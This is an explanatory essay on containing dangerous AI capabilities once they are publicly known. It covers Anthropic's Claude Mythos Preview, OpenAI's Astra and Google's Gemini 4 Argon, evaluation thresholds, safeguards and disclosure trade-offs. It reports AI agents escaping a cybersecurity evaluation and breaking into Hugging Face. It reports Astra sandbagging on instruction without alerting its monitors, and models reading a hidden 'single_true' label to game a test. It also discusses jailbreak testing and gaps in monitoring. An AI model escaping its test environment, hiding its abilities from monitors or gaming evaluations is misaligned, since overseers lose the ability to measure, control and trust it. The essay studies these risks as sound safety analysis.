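# Containment of Dangerous AI Capabilities That Are Already Publicly Known

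## What it means for a dangerous capability to be publicly known

Companies that build large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, and they publish many of the results, so people can learn that a model has a dangerous ability without being able to use it. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published a report of more than 240 pages on a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave a limited set of partner organisations access for defensive work. The report, *System Card* (2026), was the first of its kind that the company had published without putting the model on general sale.

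Whether a publicly known capability still counts as contained depends on what has become public. That can be anything from a newspaper story about a model to a file that anyone can download and run, and the difference matters a great deal to someone planning an attack.

### How developers measure and report dangerous abilities

Developers and outside bodies run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out whether it could help cause serious harm. In computer security, these tests cover two skills that Epoch AI, a research institute, distinguishes: finding a vulnerability (a weakness in a program) and developing an exploit (a way of using the weakness to make the program do something its owner never authorised). An attack needs both. Exploits were the greater worry with Mythos Preview. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026)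 gives the model's skill at building them as one of the main reasons for its limited release.

In one test, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview attack version 147 of the Firefox browser. The researchers gave the model 50 categories of crash, which its predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 had found and Mozilla had fixed in version 148, and asked it for code that would read a secret and copy it to another directory. They ran five attempts from each starting point, 250 in all. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 181 working exploits; Opus 4.6 had earlier produced two in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines code from a web page, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over an ordinary user's computer. Almost every success also relied on the same two flaws, but Mythos Preview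 still did better than the older models when the researchers removed them.

Developers publish results like these in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Outside bodies also publish results from their own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

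Many developers have committed in advance to how they will respond if a test finds a dangerous capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the independent AI evaluator METR, compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop or deter harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests, checking identities or banning accounts. OpenAI's policy, for instance, requires adequate safeguards before release for models above its "High" threshold, and already during development for models above its "Critical" threshold. Such policies still leave many decisions to the company. Anthropic's policy did not require the April decision, and because thresholds govern what a company does with a model,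 the company must still choose how much to tell the public about it.

### Four things that can become public

If a model can break into software, outsiders can learn that it exists, learn how to make it or elicit that skill from it, use it over the internet, or obtain its weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Each of these is generally more useful to an attacker than the one before.

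The existence of a dangerous capability is the hardest part to keep secret. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March, twelve days before Anthropic announced the model, that the company had left a draft of the announcement in a publicly searchable data store. The draft called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic closed the store when *Fortune* magazine told it of the leak, but by then the news was out, and no company can retract such news. An attacker who reads it learns that searching for flaws by machine is now worthwhile, but doesn't get a specific flaw or a tool for finding one.

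A developer can also disclose that a dangerous capability exists without publishing the details. More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found by April were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues described most of them only in general terms. For some, they published hashes, which are short strings computed from each unpublished document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct a document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can use the hash to check that it is the one the company held in April.

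The method has two parts, and Anthropic treated them differently. It published the way of eliciting the skill, which is very simple. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and told the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. To spread the work, they had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned a separate copy of the model to each file, starting with the top-ranked ones. A final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and interesting. A competent engineer would have come up with something similar in an afternoon. The procedure is also only as effective as the model it runs on. With Opus 4.6, which anyone could use, it found serious flaws almost everywhere the team looked but produced very few exploits.

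Anthropic attributes the model's jump in general ability to advances by its human researchers and has not published the details, which it describes as too sensitive. This secrecy may offer little protection. Carlini and colleagues write that nobody trained Mythos Preview specifically to break into software, and that the skill emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a rival that makes comparable general progress will get the same skill without learning Anthropic's method. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it expected such capabilities to proliferate before long, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

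GPT-2 is the precedent for releasing some parts of a capability and withholding others. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced a model that wrote fluent text. It released a technical paper and a much smaller version, but withheld the full model for fear of misuse. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the largest weights. By August, while those weights were still private, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. When it released the full model in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

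CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many researchers at the time saw the delay as a bid for attention. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the 2026 decision also had elements of a publicity stunt. Anthropic may well have enjoyed the publicity, but AISI's tests make it hard to argue that the ability itself was hype.

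Hosted use means the developer keeps the model on computers it controls and users send requests over the internet. For most would-be attackers, getting this access is the step that matters. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and found a complete, working one the next morning. Hosted use is also inexpensive. A thousand runs against the OpenBSD operating system cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

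Hosted use is also the only one of the four that a developer can take back. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, lists ways a host can act after release, which include monitoring use, limiting its rate, tightening the safeguards, cutting off a customer, and shutting the model down. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced on 12 June that the company was disabling two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer. Eighteen days later the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Withdrawal only blocks future requests, however, so an exploit that someone obtained before the shutdown would still work afterwards unless someone had fixed the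 flaw.

Weights are different because whoever holds them can run the model and alter it. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer has none of a host's control over the downloaded copies. Anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, retrain the model for another purpose and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. Even *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which supports open release in tiers, describes the resulting access as permanent. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that developers should therefore take any measures against misuse before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some control remains with the sites that distribute models, which can check who is downloading, and with the businesses that run them for others. Developers can also choose intermediate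 arrangements, such as releasing weights only to approved researchers, though these depend on the researchers not passing them on.

Someone who has a model's weights still needs suitable hardware to turn them into a working tool. Commey notes that when the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it. The smaller of the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in 2025 needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. A requirement as large as Kimi K3's keeps out lone hobbyists and small hospitals, but it would hardly hinder a state agency.

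### Containment, secrecy and sealed test environments

Containment here means limiting who can use a dangerous capability, and for what. Anthropic's terms for Mythos Preview did both by admitting selected organisations and restricting them to cybersecurity work. Secrecy limits who knows about the capability, and either can fail without the other. The March leak ended the secrecy around Mythos Preview but did not let any outsider use it. If a thief copied the weights of a model nobody had heard of, containment would fail even if the model stayed secret. So publishing a dangerous result does not mean giving up on containment, although it may make containment harder by telling people what is worth stealing or imitating.

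Engineers also use "containment" to mean keeping a model inside a sealed test environment, like the disconnected containers in which Anthropic ran its experiments, which is a separate problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's investigation traced the intrusion mainly to a research model that only its own staff could use. No customer was involved, so stricter checks on customers would have made no difference.

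### One skill, several kinds of user

The skills needed to defend software and to attack it mostly overlap, because repairing a program and breaking into it both require finding its weaknesses first. A developer therefore can't easily release the defensive skill while withholding the offensive one. Carlini and colleagues observe that the improvements that made Mythos Preview better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them.

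Even writing an exploit has a defensive use, because it helps a maintainer with hundreds of bug reports tell which flaws are serious. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 17 years. The researchers might have dismissed it as harmless after reading the code, because compilers usually insert guard values that catch this kind of error. They noticed that the compiler had inserted none here only when they tried to exploit the flaw. The model's working exploit gave anyone on the internet full control of an affected server.

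Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was and protects only those who have installed it. The researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 as potentially exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to write exploits for these succeeded. Anthropic's scheme for monitoring requests reflects this overlap between attack and defence. It classes making computer worms as almost never innocent, developing exploits as sometimes innocent, and searching for vulnerabilities as often innocent.

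If the skill itself cannot be divided, the remaining choice is who gets access to it, and Commey's distinctions between groups of users are useful here. If a developer shuts out well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, they can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, use a foreign model, or train their own model on a hosted model's answers. Opportunistic attackers have few such options, and their numbers grow as access becomes cheaper and easier. Defenders are a scattered group of software maintainers, companies and public bodies. Some are very large, but many have no more money or expertise than opportunistic attackers.

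The same disclosure can therefore help one of these groups a lot and another not at all. A paper on how to train a powerful model may help a state agency but is useless to a teenager with a laptop, who relies almost entirely on hosted models. As Commey puts it, withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the same capability. Under-resourced defenders are often among them, so a restriction can delay them longer than the sophisticated attackers it is aimed at. The restriction may still be the right policy if the opportunistic attackers it stops would have done more damage than the excluded defenders could have prevented.

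## From a published evaluation to a release decision

After an evaluation, a developer still has to compare the result with a threshold, choose and test safeguards, decide whether to release the model, and keep checking it once people are using it. A mistake at any of these steps can put a dangerous ability in the wrong hands, even if every published number is accurate. Evaluations changed three important releases in 2026, but in all three the developer itself chose how to respond.

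### What a test can establish

A capability evaluation is good evidence that a model can do something but poor evidence that it can't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a success as a lower bound on ability. A failure gives no upper bound, because the testers may have phrased the task badly, given the model poor tools or stopped too soon.

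On the cybersecurity benchmark CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime later tested the same model, without retraining it, in better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and act on the results. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. A developer who relied on the first result would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of up to 20.

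The problem is less severe for misuse than for some other risks, because testers only have to find what attackers could find. They can gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training, or by training the model further on dangerous tasks. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs this way but might not match a state agency, and the advantage disappears if someone steals the weights.

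Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that tests can give early warning. Developers hope to see weaker "precursor" skills before the dangerous ones appear, but a single general improvement could produce both at once. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview partly supports this worry. The older Opus 4.6 was skilled at finding flaws, which gave some warning, but its poor record with Firefox exploits gave little hint of how well Mythos Preview would do.

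*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) accepts the point about lower bounds and recommends a safety margin. That is sensible, but nobody knows how wide the margin should be, and few companies would plan for a twentyfold error.

Results for newer models can also be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company released on 3 September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. This benchmark tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because Astra may have encountered some of the flaws in its training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but took control by using a different one it remembered. Because Astra relied partly on memory,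 the result is weaker evidence of its ability to exploit flaws that nobody has described yet.

OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These results are much stronger evidence than the perfect score.

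A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart raised this possibility in 2024. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. This doesn't show that Astra ever held back on its own, but a low score is less reassuring from a model that can do this.

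High scores can mislead too, because a test is only a stand-in for the harm people fear. Astra scored 48% on OpenAI's written test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols, while the 80th-percentile score among twelve biologists with doctorates was 36%. This result does not show that an amateur with Astra can do an expert's laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested that kind of inference on earlier models in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not significant. So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the models were a year older than Astra.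 Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat a written score as a measure of what a novice can do in a laboratory.

A successful test is closer to real harm in cybersecurity, because it produces a working attack. But real targets often have several layers of defence. Irregular, a security company, tested Astra against real software and hardware, and OpenAI published the results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its extra protections in place, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

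### Comparing the result with a threshold

Once a developer has an evaluation result, it has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Deciding how many systems count as "many", and how hardened they must be, requires judgement.

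OpenAI's experts set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra had developed an attack that broke out of the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

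OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. It was right to be cautious, but a less cautious company could have pointed to Irregular's failure to break any fully hardened target and reached the opposite conclusion under the same definition.

Numerical thresholds also depend on judgement. OpenAI set the thresholds for three of its newer biology tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledges that setting them is difficult. It retired another test partly because some versions of the model had inferred that only one of the five candidate answers was correct, which the testers had meant to withhold. They inferred this from a label in the test's software that contained the words "single_true".

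Most companies' policies are vaguer than this. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve developers' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Few companies stated how much risk they would accept, or at what level of AI capability they would pause development.

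These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company with a poor document may still behave well. But outsiders can't hold a company to a vague commitment. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards once a model reaches some level of ability, almost any safeguard will satisfy the promise.

### Choosing safeguards and testing them

To choose safeguards well, a developer needs to measure what the model can do without any safeguards and how much of that a user can still get with safeguards in place. Bowen and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI call these pre-mitigation and post-mitigation evaluations, and argue that either one alone can mislead.

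If the unrestricted model is dangerous but the restricted one refuses reliably, the developer can reasonably offer the restricted model as a hosted service but should not publish the weights. If the unrestricted model is harmless, weak refusals do little damage for now, though the developer should fix them before building anything stronger. A dangerous model that refuses poorly is not ready for release in any form.

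To show the difference in practice, the researchers first gave four models of the time about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. The models almost never refused, so their scores were a rough measure of their knowledge. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and used an automatic grader to measure how often each model complied.

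OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored highest on the multiple-choice chemistry questions, with 70–75% correct, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1, which had about the same chemistry score, complied with 10–15%, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

This was a demonstration rather than a safety assessment. With only 39 requests, a single answer changes the compliance rate by more than two percentage points. The researchers also had no access to unrestricted models, so they estimated those models' capabilities from the public versions. They acknowledge that their conclusions depend heavily on the threshold. If a score of 60% on the chemistry questions is too dangerous, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards before any deployment. If scores up to 80% are acceptable, all four models could go on sale.

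At the time, few developers reported results for both a "low-refusal" version of a model and the version with safeguards. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI had done so for o1, while Anthropic reported only on the low-refusal version and Google only on the one with safeguards. Meta published one sentence about its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, saying that it had found no meaningful help to malicious actors.

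OpenAI's reporting on Astra shows how much the second measurement can matter. With the ordinary safeguards on, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. In Daybreak Blue, the configuration for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. A reader who saw only one of these figures would either think the model harmless or greatly overestimate what the public can do with it.

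The safeguards then need testing against people trying to get past them. On a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The comparison favors Astra, the newer model, because OpenAI built the prompts to defeat its older models. However, the test covered only the model's own refusals, not the filters that run alongside it in the public product.

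OpenAI also had four private organisations attack the whole system, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the system to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then took steps to block them. Part of this search used about 200,000 hours of processor time. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find.

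Safeguard tests are one-sided in the same way as capability tests. If nobody has found a way past a safeguard, there may still be one, and a determined attacker has much longer to look for it than a team working towards a launch date.

### What outside testers get to see

A developer that designs the test, sets the threshold and sells the model has a conflict of interest. Outside testers can help, but they depend on the developer for access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information about it and too little time. Any of these limits can make a tester miss a dangerous ability.

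The taxonomy has three levels of access. At the lowest, a tester can only send requests and read the answers, much like a customer. At the middle level, the tester gets some view of the system's workings and substantial information about it. At the highest, the tester can examine the model's internals directly. More access improves testing but creates more chances for a leak, a serious concern with a model that can write exploits.

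OpenAI gave outside testers more access to Astra than customers get. The organisations that looked for jailbreaks could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. But OpenAI chose the testers and published their findings in its own report.

Even an outside tester with long experience can fail to get a usable measurement of a model's capabilities, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. When that happens, the release decision depends more on the developer's own results, and the public has no independent figure to compare them with.

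### Three releases that evaluations changed

People at the company make the final decision, and they have to consider more than the test results. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leaders decide. For Astra, they relied on an internal report on safeguards, parts of which the company keeps secret because attackers could use them. They also had commercial reasons to release Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees selling defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

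Anthropic's decision on Mythos Preview in April was the most restrictive of the three. The company reserved the model for selected partners, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, largely because of the exploits the model wrote in tests.

Neither Anthropic's written policy nor the formal comparison of the evaluation results with a threshold required the company to withhold the model from sale. Its leaders did so because they took the results seriously. In this case their judgement was more cautious than the rules, but a policy that leaves so much to judgement would also have let less careful leaders sell the model.

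OpenAI's decision on Astra took shape over about four weeks. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Given the weakness of capability tests, OpenAI sensibly began to act when it could no longer show that the model was below the Critical threshold, without waiting for proof that it had crossed it. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the weights, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

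The company also slowed its training of new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. Axios wrote in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The evaluation was only part of the cause, since OpenAI began the two-week pause in response to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

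By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It announced that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity features at first, and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, and would create more friction at launch than the company ultimately intended.

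Two days later, and 27 days after the first warning, OpenAI released Astra to the public. The evaluation had delayed the launch and limited what most customers could do with the model. Anthropic had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, whereas OpenAI gave the public access to Astra and relied on refusals and filters to withhold one group of skills. OpenAI's approach gives many more people the benefits, but it depends much more on the safeguards working.

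Google took a middle course with Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September for coding, office work and cyber defence, and said it would be "rolling out soon". Selected defenders got it first through the Fairwind Program, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

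Businesses and developers who pay to build on the model were next in line for access, along with subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan. Kanchwala (2026) noted in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that the company had not confirmed a date for general launch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) treats the Fairwind Program as one of the model's safety measures. It also reports separate assessments of cyber ability, the safeguards' coverage and their resistance to jailbreaks, much as Bowen and colleagues had recommended.

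A staged release like this gives defenders a head start without keeping everyone else out indefinitely. In the first stage, Google checks its Fairwind partners and limits what they may do. After that, a subscriber only has to pay, so safety rests mainly on the filters and on what Google notices while people are using the model.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each chose to restrict their models. Some developers are legally required to publish safety information, but these three companies decided for themselves what their results meant and who should get the model first. A competitor with the same results could have chosen differently.

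### Checks after release, and harm before it

A release decision is based on what testers knew at the time, and that knowledge goes out of date. Users may find better scaffolding, as Project Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo, or a new jailbreak. A developer therefore has to keep watching for misuse and be ready to tighten safeguards.

OpenAI reviews accounts that show a pattern of dangerous requests and can restrict or ban them. This is difficult because a user can divide an attack into innocent-looking steps and spread them over several accounts. For Astra, OpenAI also runs a monitor that checks whether the model is acting outside its instructions and can pause a conversation. Some requests reach the model without an identifier that connects them, so the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically stop the work. OpenAI also warns that a harmful action may take place before the monitor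 intervenes.

A dangerous evaluation can also cause harm before there is any release to decide on, and publishing its results does not make the test itself safer. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation meant to inform later decisions. OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and extended its monitoring to training and evaluation. It estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

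### Why publication still helps

Although much can go wrong after the test, publishing an evaluation is still useful, mainly because it lets outsiders find mistakes, compare developers and hold them to what they have said.

Most of the criticisms in this section depend on published details. Readers know that OpenAI's experts and Irregular had different levels of success against hardened targets because OpenAI published both results. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had recalled an old flaw during ExploitBench, so readers can discount the perfect score. If a company published only that its model "meets our Critical threshold," critics would have no details to examine.

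Publication can also lead to corrections. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended its report to say that observing no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour did not establish reliability. Later that month, it corrected some health scores that a faulty set-up had distorted. Other developers can benefit too. While testing Astra on a public benchmark for finding flaws, OpenAI discovered that the grading software could not reliably identify a flaw's cause, and reported an improved method to its maintainers.

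Companies' evaluations can be compared only if they use shared tests and report enough detail to interpret the results. Bowen and colleagues could contrast OpenAI's reporting with Meta's single sentence only because both were public, and the contrast puts some pressure on the company with weaker reporting. Barnett and Thiergart don't think evaluations can guarantee safety, but they still see value in shared reference points for arguments about regulation and the pace of development.

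An early announcement makes it harder for a company to change its mind quietly. Once OpenAI had said on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it could hardly have released the model a month later as an ordinary product, because reporters, customers and governments would have asked what had changed. This constraint works only on companies that care about their reputation, and only if they disclose the bad results along with the good ones.

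Some of the detail that would help a critic would also help an attacker. In such cases, Bowen and colleagues propose that companies give their full methods and results in confidence to a government body such as an AI safety institute, which would then publish a summary. They also want these bodies to be able to test the unrestricted models themselves, so that the summary would not depend on the developer's word.

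## What publication tells attackers and defenders

Bowen and colleagues propose that a company give its full test results to a government body and only a summary to everyone else. A company that does this has decided that the public is safer without some true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, defining an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He added that people easily overlook such hazards because they are often subtler than physical threats.

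*Types of information hazards* lists Bostrom's types, three of which fit capability evaluations well. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in computer security, working code that exploits an unpatched flaw. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. Anthropic's procedure for using Mythos Preview to find flaws is a mild example. An attention hazard comes from merely drawing attention to a powerful idea.

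Developers can withhold data fairly easily, as Anthropic did with most of the unpatched vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found. But they can't publish a dangerous result without drawing attention to it. The main news in April was that a model could write working attacks on browsers, and Anthropic's report would not have been worth publishing without that result.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

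Defenders read the same reports as attackers, so a developer also has to ask which side gains more from publication. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a framework for answering this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Its factors include whether people outside the scientific community might discover the knowledge independently and whether adequate defensive measures are possible. They expect the balance to differ between scientific fields.

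Publishing something does little harm if attackers would soon have learned it anyway, as with Anthropic's search procedure, which was easy to reinvent. Publishing may do a lot of good if defenders can turn the knowledge into a fix, as with a software flaw whose maker has a patch ready. Publishing a recipe for a dangerous pathogen would help attackers more and defenders less, because few people could work it out alone and a vaccine takes much longer to produce than a patch.

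Deciding whether to publish is difficult when attackers will probably find out soon but defenders need years to respond. Publishing gives attackers the information sooner, but if the developer stays silent, defenders may not start preparing until an attack forces them to.

Security researchers have a routine, called coordinated disclosure, for publishing dangerous knowledge. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to prepare a patch (often around 90 days), and then publishes. The wait protects users while they have no defence. The deadline matters because a maker that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely would have less reason to fix it.

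Shevlane and Dafoe found that people discussing AI research had borrowed concepts and conclusions from the disclosure of software flaws. They accept that disclosing such flaws often favours defence, but argue that nobody can assume the same of publishing AI research.

The analogy works for the individual flaws that Mythos Preview finds. Mozilla can patch each one in Firefox, so Anthropic can report them in the usual way. But the analogy fails for the model's general ability to find flaws in Firefox or any other program, which nobody can patch. Every software maintainer would have to search its own code first, and the ability would still exist afterward. A delay is useful only if defenders spend it finding and fixing flaws, and they fix them much more slowly than AI models find them.

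AI has no equivalent of the disclosure deadline either. In software, an outsider finds the flaw and can pressure the maker to act by threatening to publish it. An AI developer usually discovers its own model's capabilities, so no outsider has an unpublished finding to pressure it with.

### What rivals learn from an announcement

Even an announcement with no technical detail is useful to a competitor. A company considering an expensive project has to allow for the chance that the goal is out of reach. A rival's announcement that it has succeeded removes that doubt, and if the rival also mentions what kind of model it used, the company has some idea where to spend its money.

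The best-studied example is the spread of language models like GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Cottier (2022) traced nine such models and concluded that publicity about GPT-3's abilities and the release of open-source tools had sped up their development. The cost of computing power held many groups back.

DeepMind produced Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3's publication, according to Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's work. Outsiders could not obtain the weights of an equally good model until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after GPT-3. Until then, most groups with a comparable model had built it through their own incremental research.

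This history doesn't show how much the announcement alone mattered, because OpenAI had also published a paper on how GPT-3 worked. Seven months is also short enough that DeepMind may already have been working in the same direction. Still, the history gives little reason to hope that a rival will ignore a striking result.

There is good evidence from 2025 and 2026 that separate groups reach similar results, but much less evidence about whether announcements cause this. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that another team had independently attacked HAWK using a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and a different mathematical route.

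Anthropic described Mythos Preview in April, and four months later OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much Anthropic's announcement contributed, if at all. If the skill comes from general progress in coding, as Carlini and colleagues believe, then every leading developer was already investing in that progress, and the announcement probably changed their plans less than GPT-3 did.

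### The cryptography disclosures of late 2026

In November and December 2026, Anthropic published one set of discoveries about encryption in full, while Anthropic and OpenAI withheld another. Encryption protects bank logins, messages and much else on the internet, and most of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so governments and companies have begun moving to "post-quantum" methods that rely on different ones.

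Anthropic had already published its attack on HAWK, along with an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. This was an easy choice because neither result affected any system in use, as Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains. HAWK was still only a candidate, and the AES attack worked on seven of the cipher's ten rounds of scrambling.

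On 30 November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its model had found, along with proofs. The algorithm attacks some hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that have a repeating algebraic structure. Several post-quantum standards depend on problems of this kind.

Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), who published their verdict the day the results were released. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains why a striking theorem was no practical threat. The lattices have two parameters, the size of each structured block, *n*, and the number of blocks, *k*. For a fixed *k*, the attack's running time grows roughly as *n* raised to a multiple of log *n*, far more slowly than cryptographers had expected.

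But the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain strength by increasing *k*, which makes the attack require much more computation. CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations against even the weakest versions of these standards. Older attacks need less computation but are also far from practical.

Publication was a good choice here. Defenders could act on CIRG's advice to use the highest security level they can support and to combine methods based on different mathematics. Attackers got nothing they could use yet. However, CIRG expects someone to improve the algorithm, and the published version gives whoever tries a place to start.

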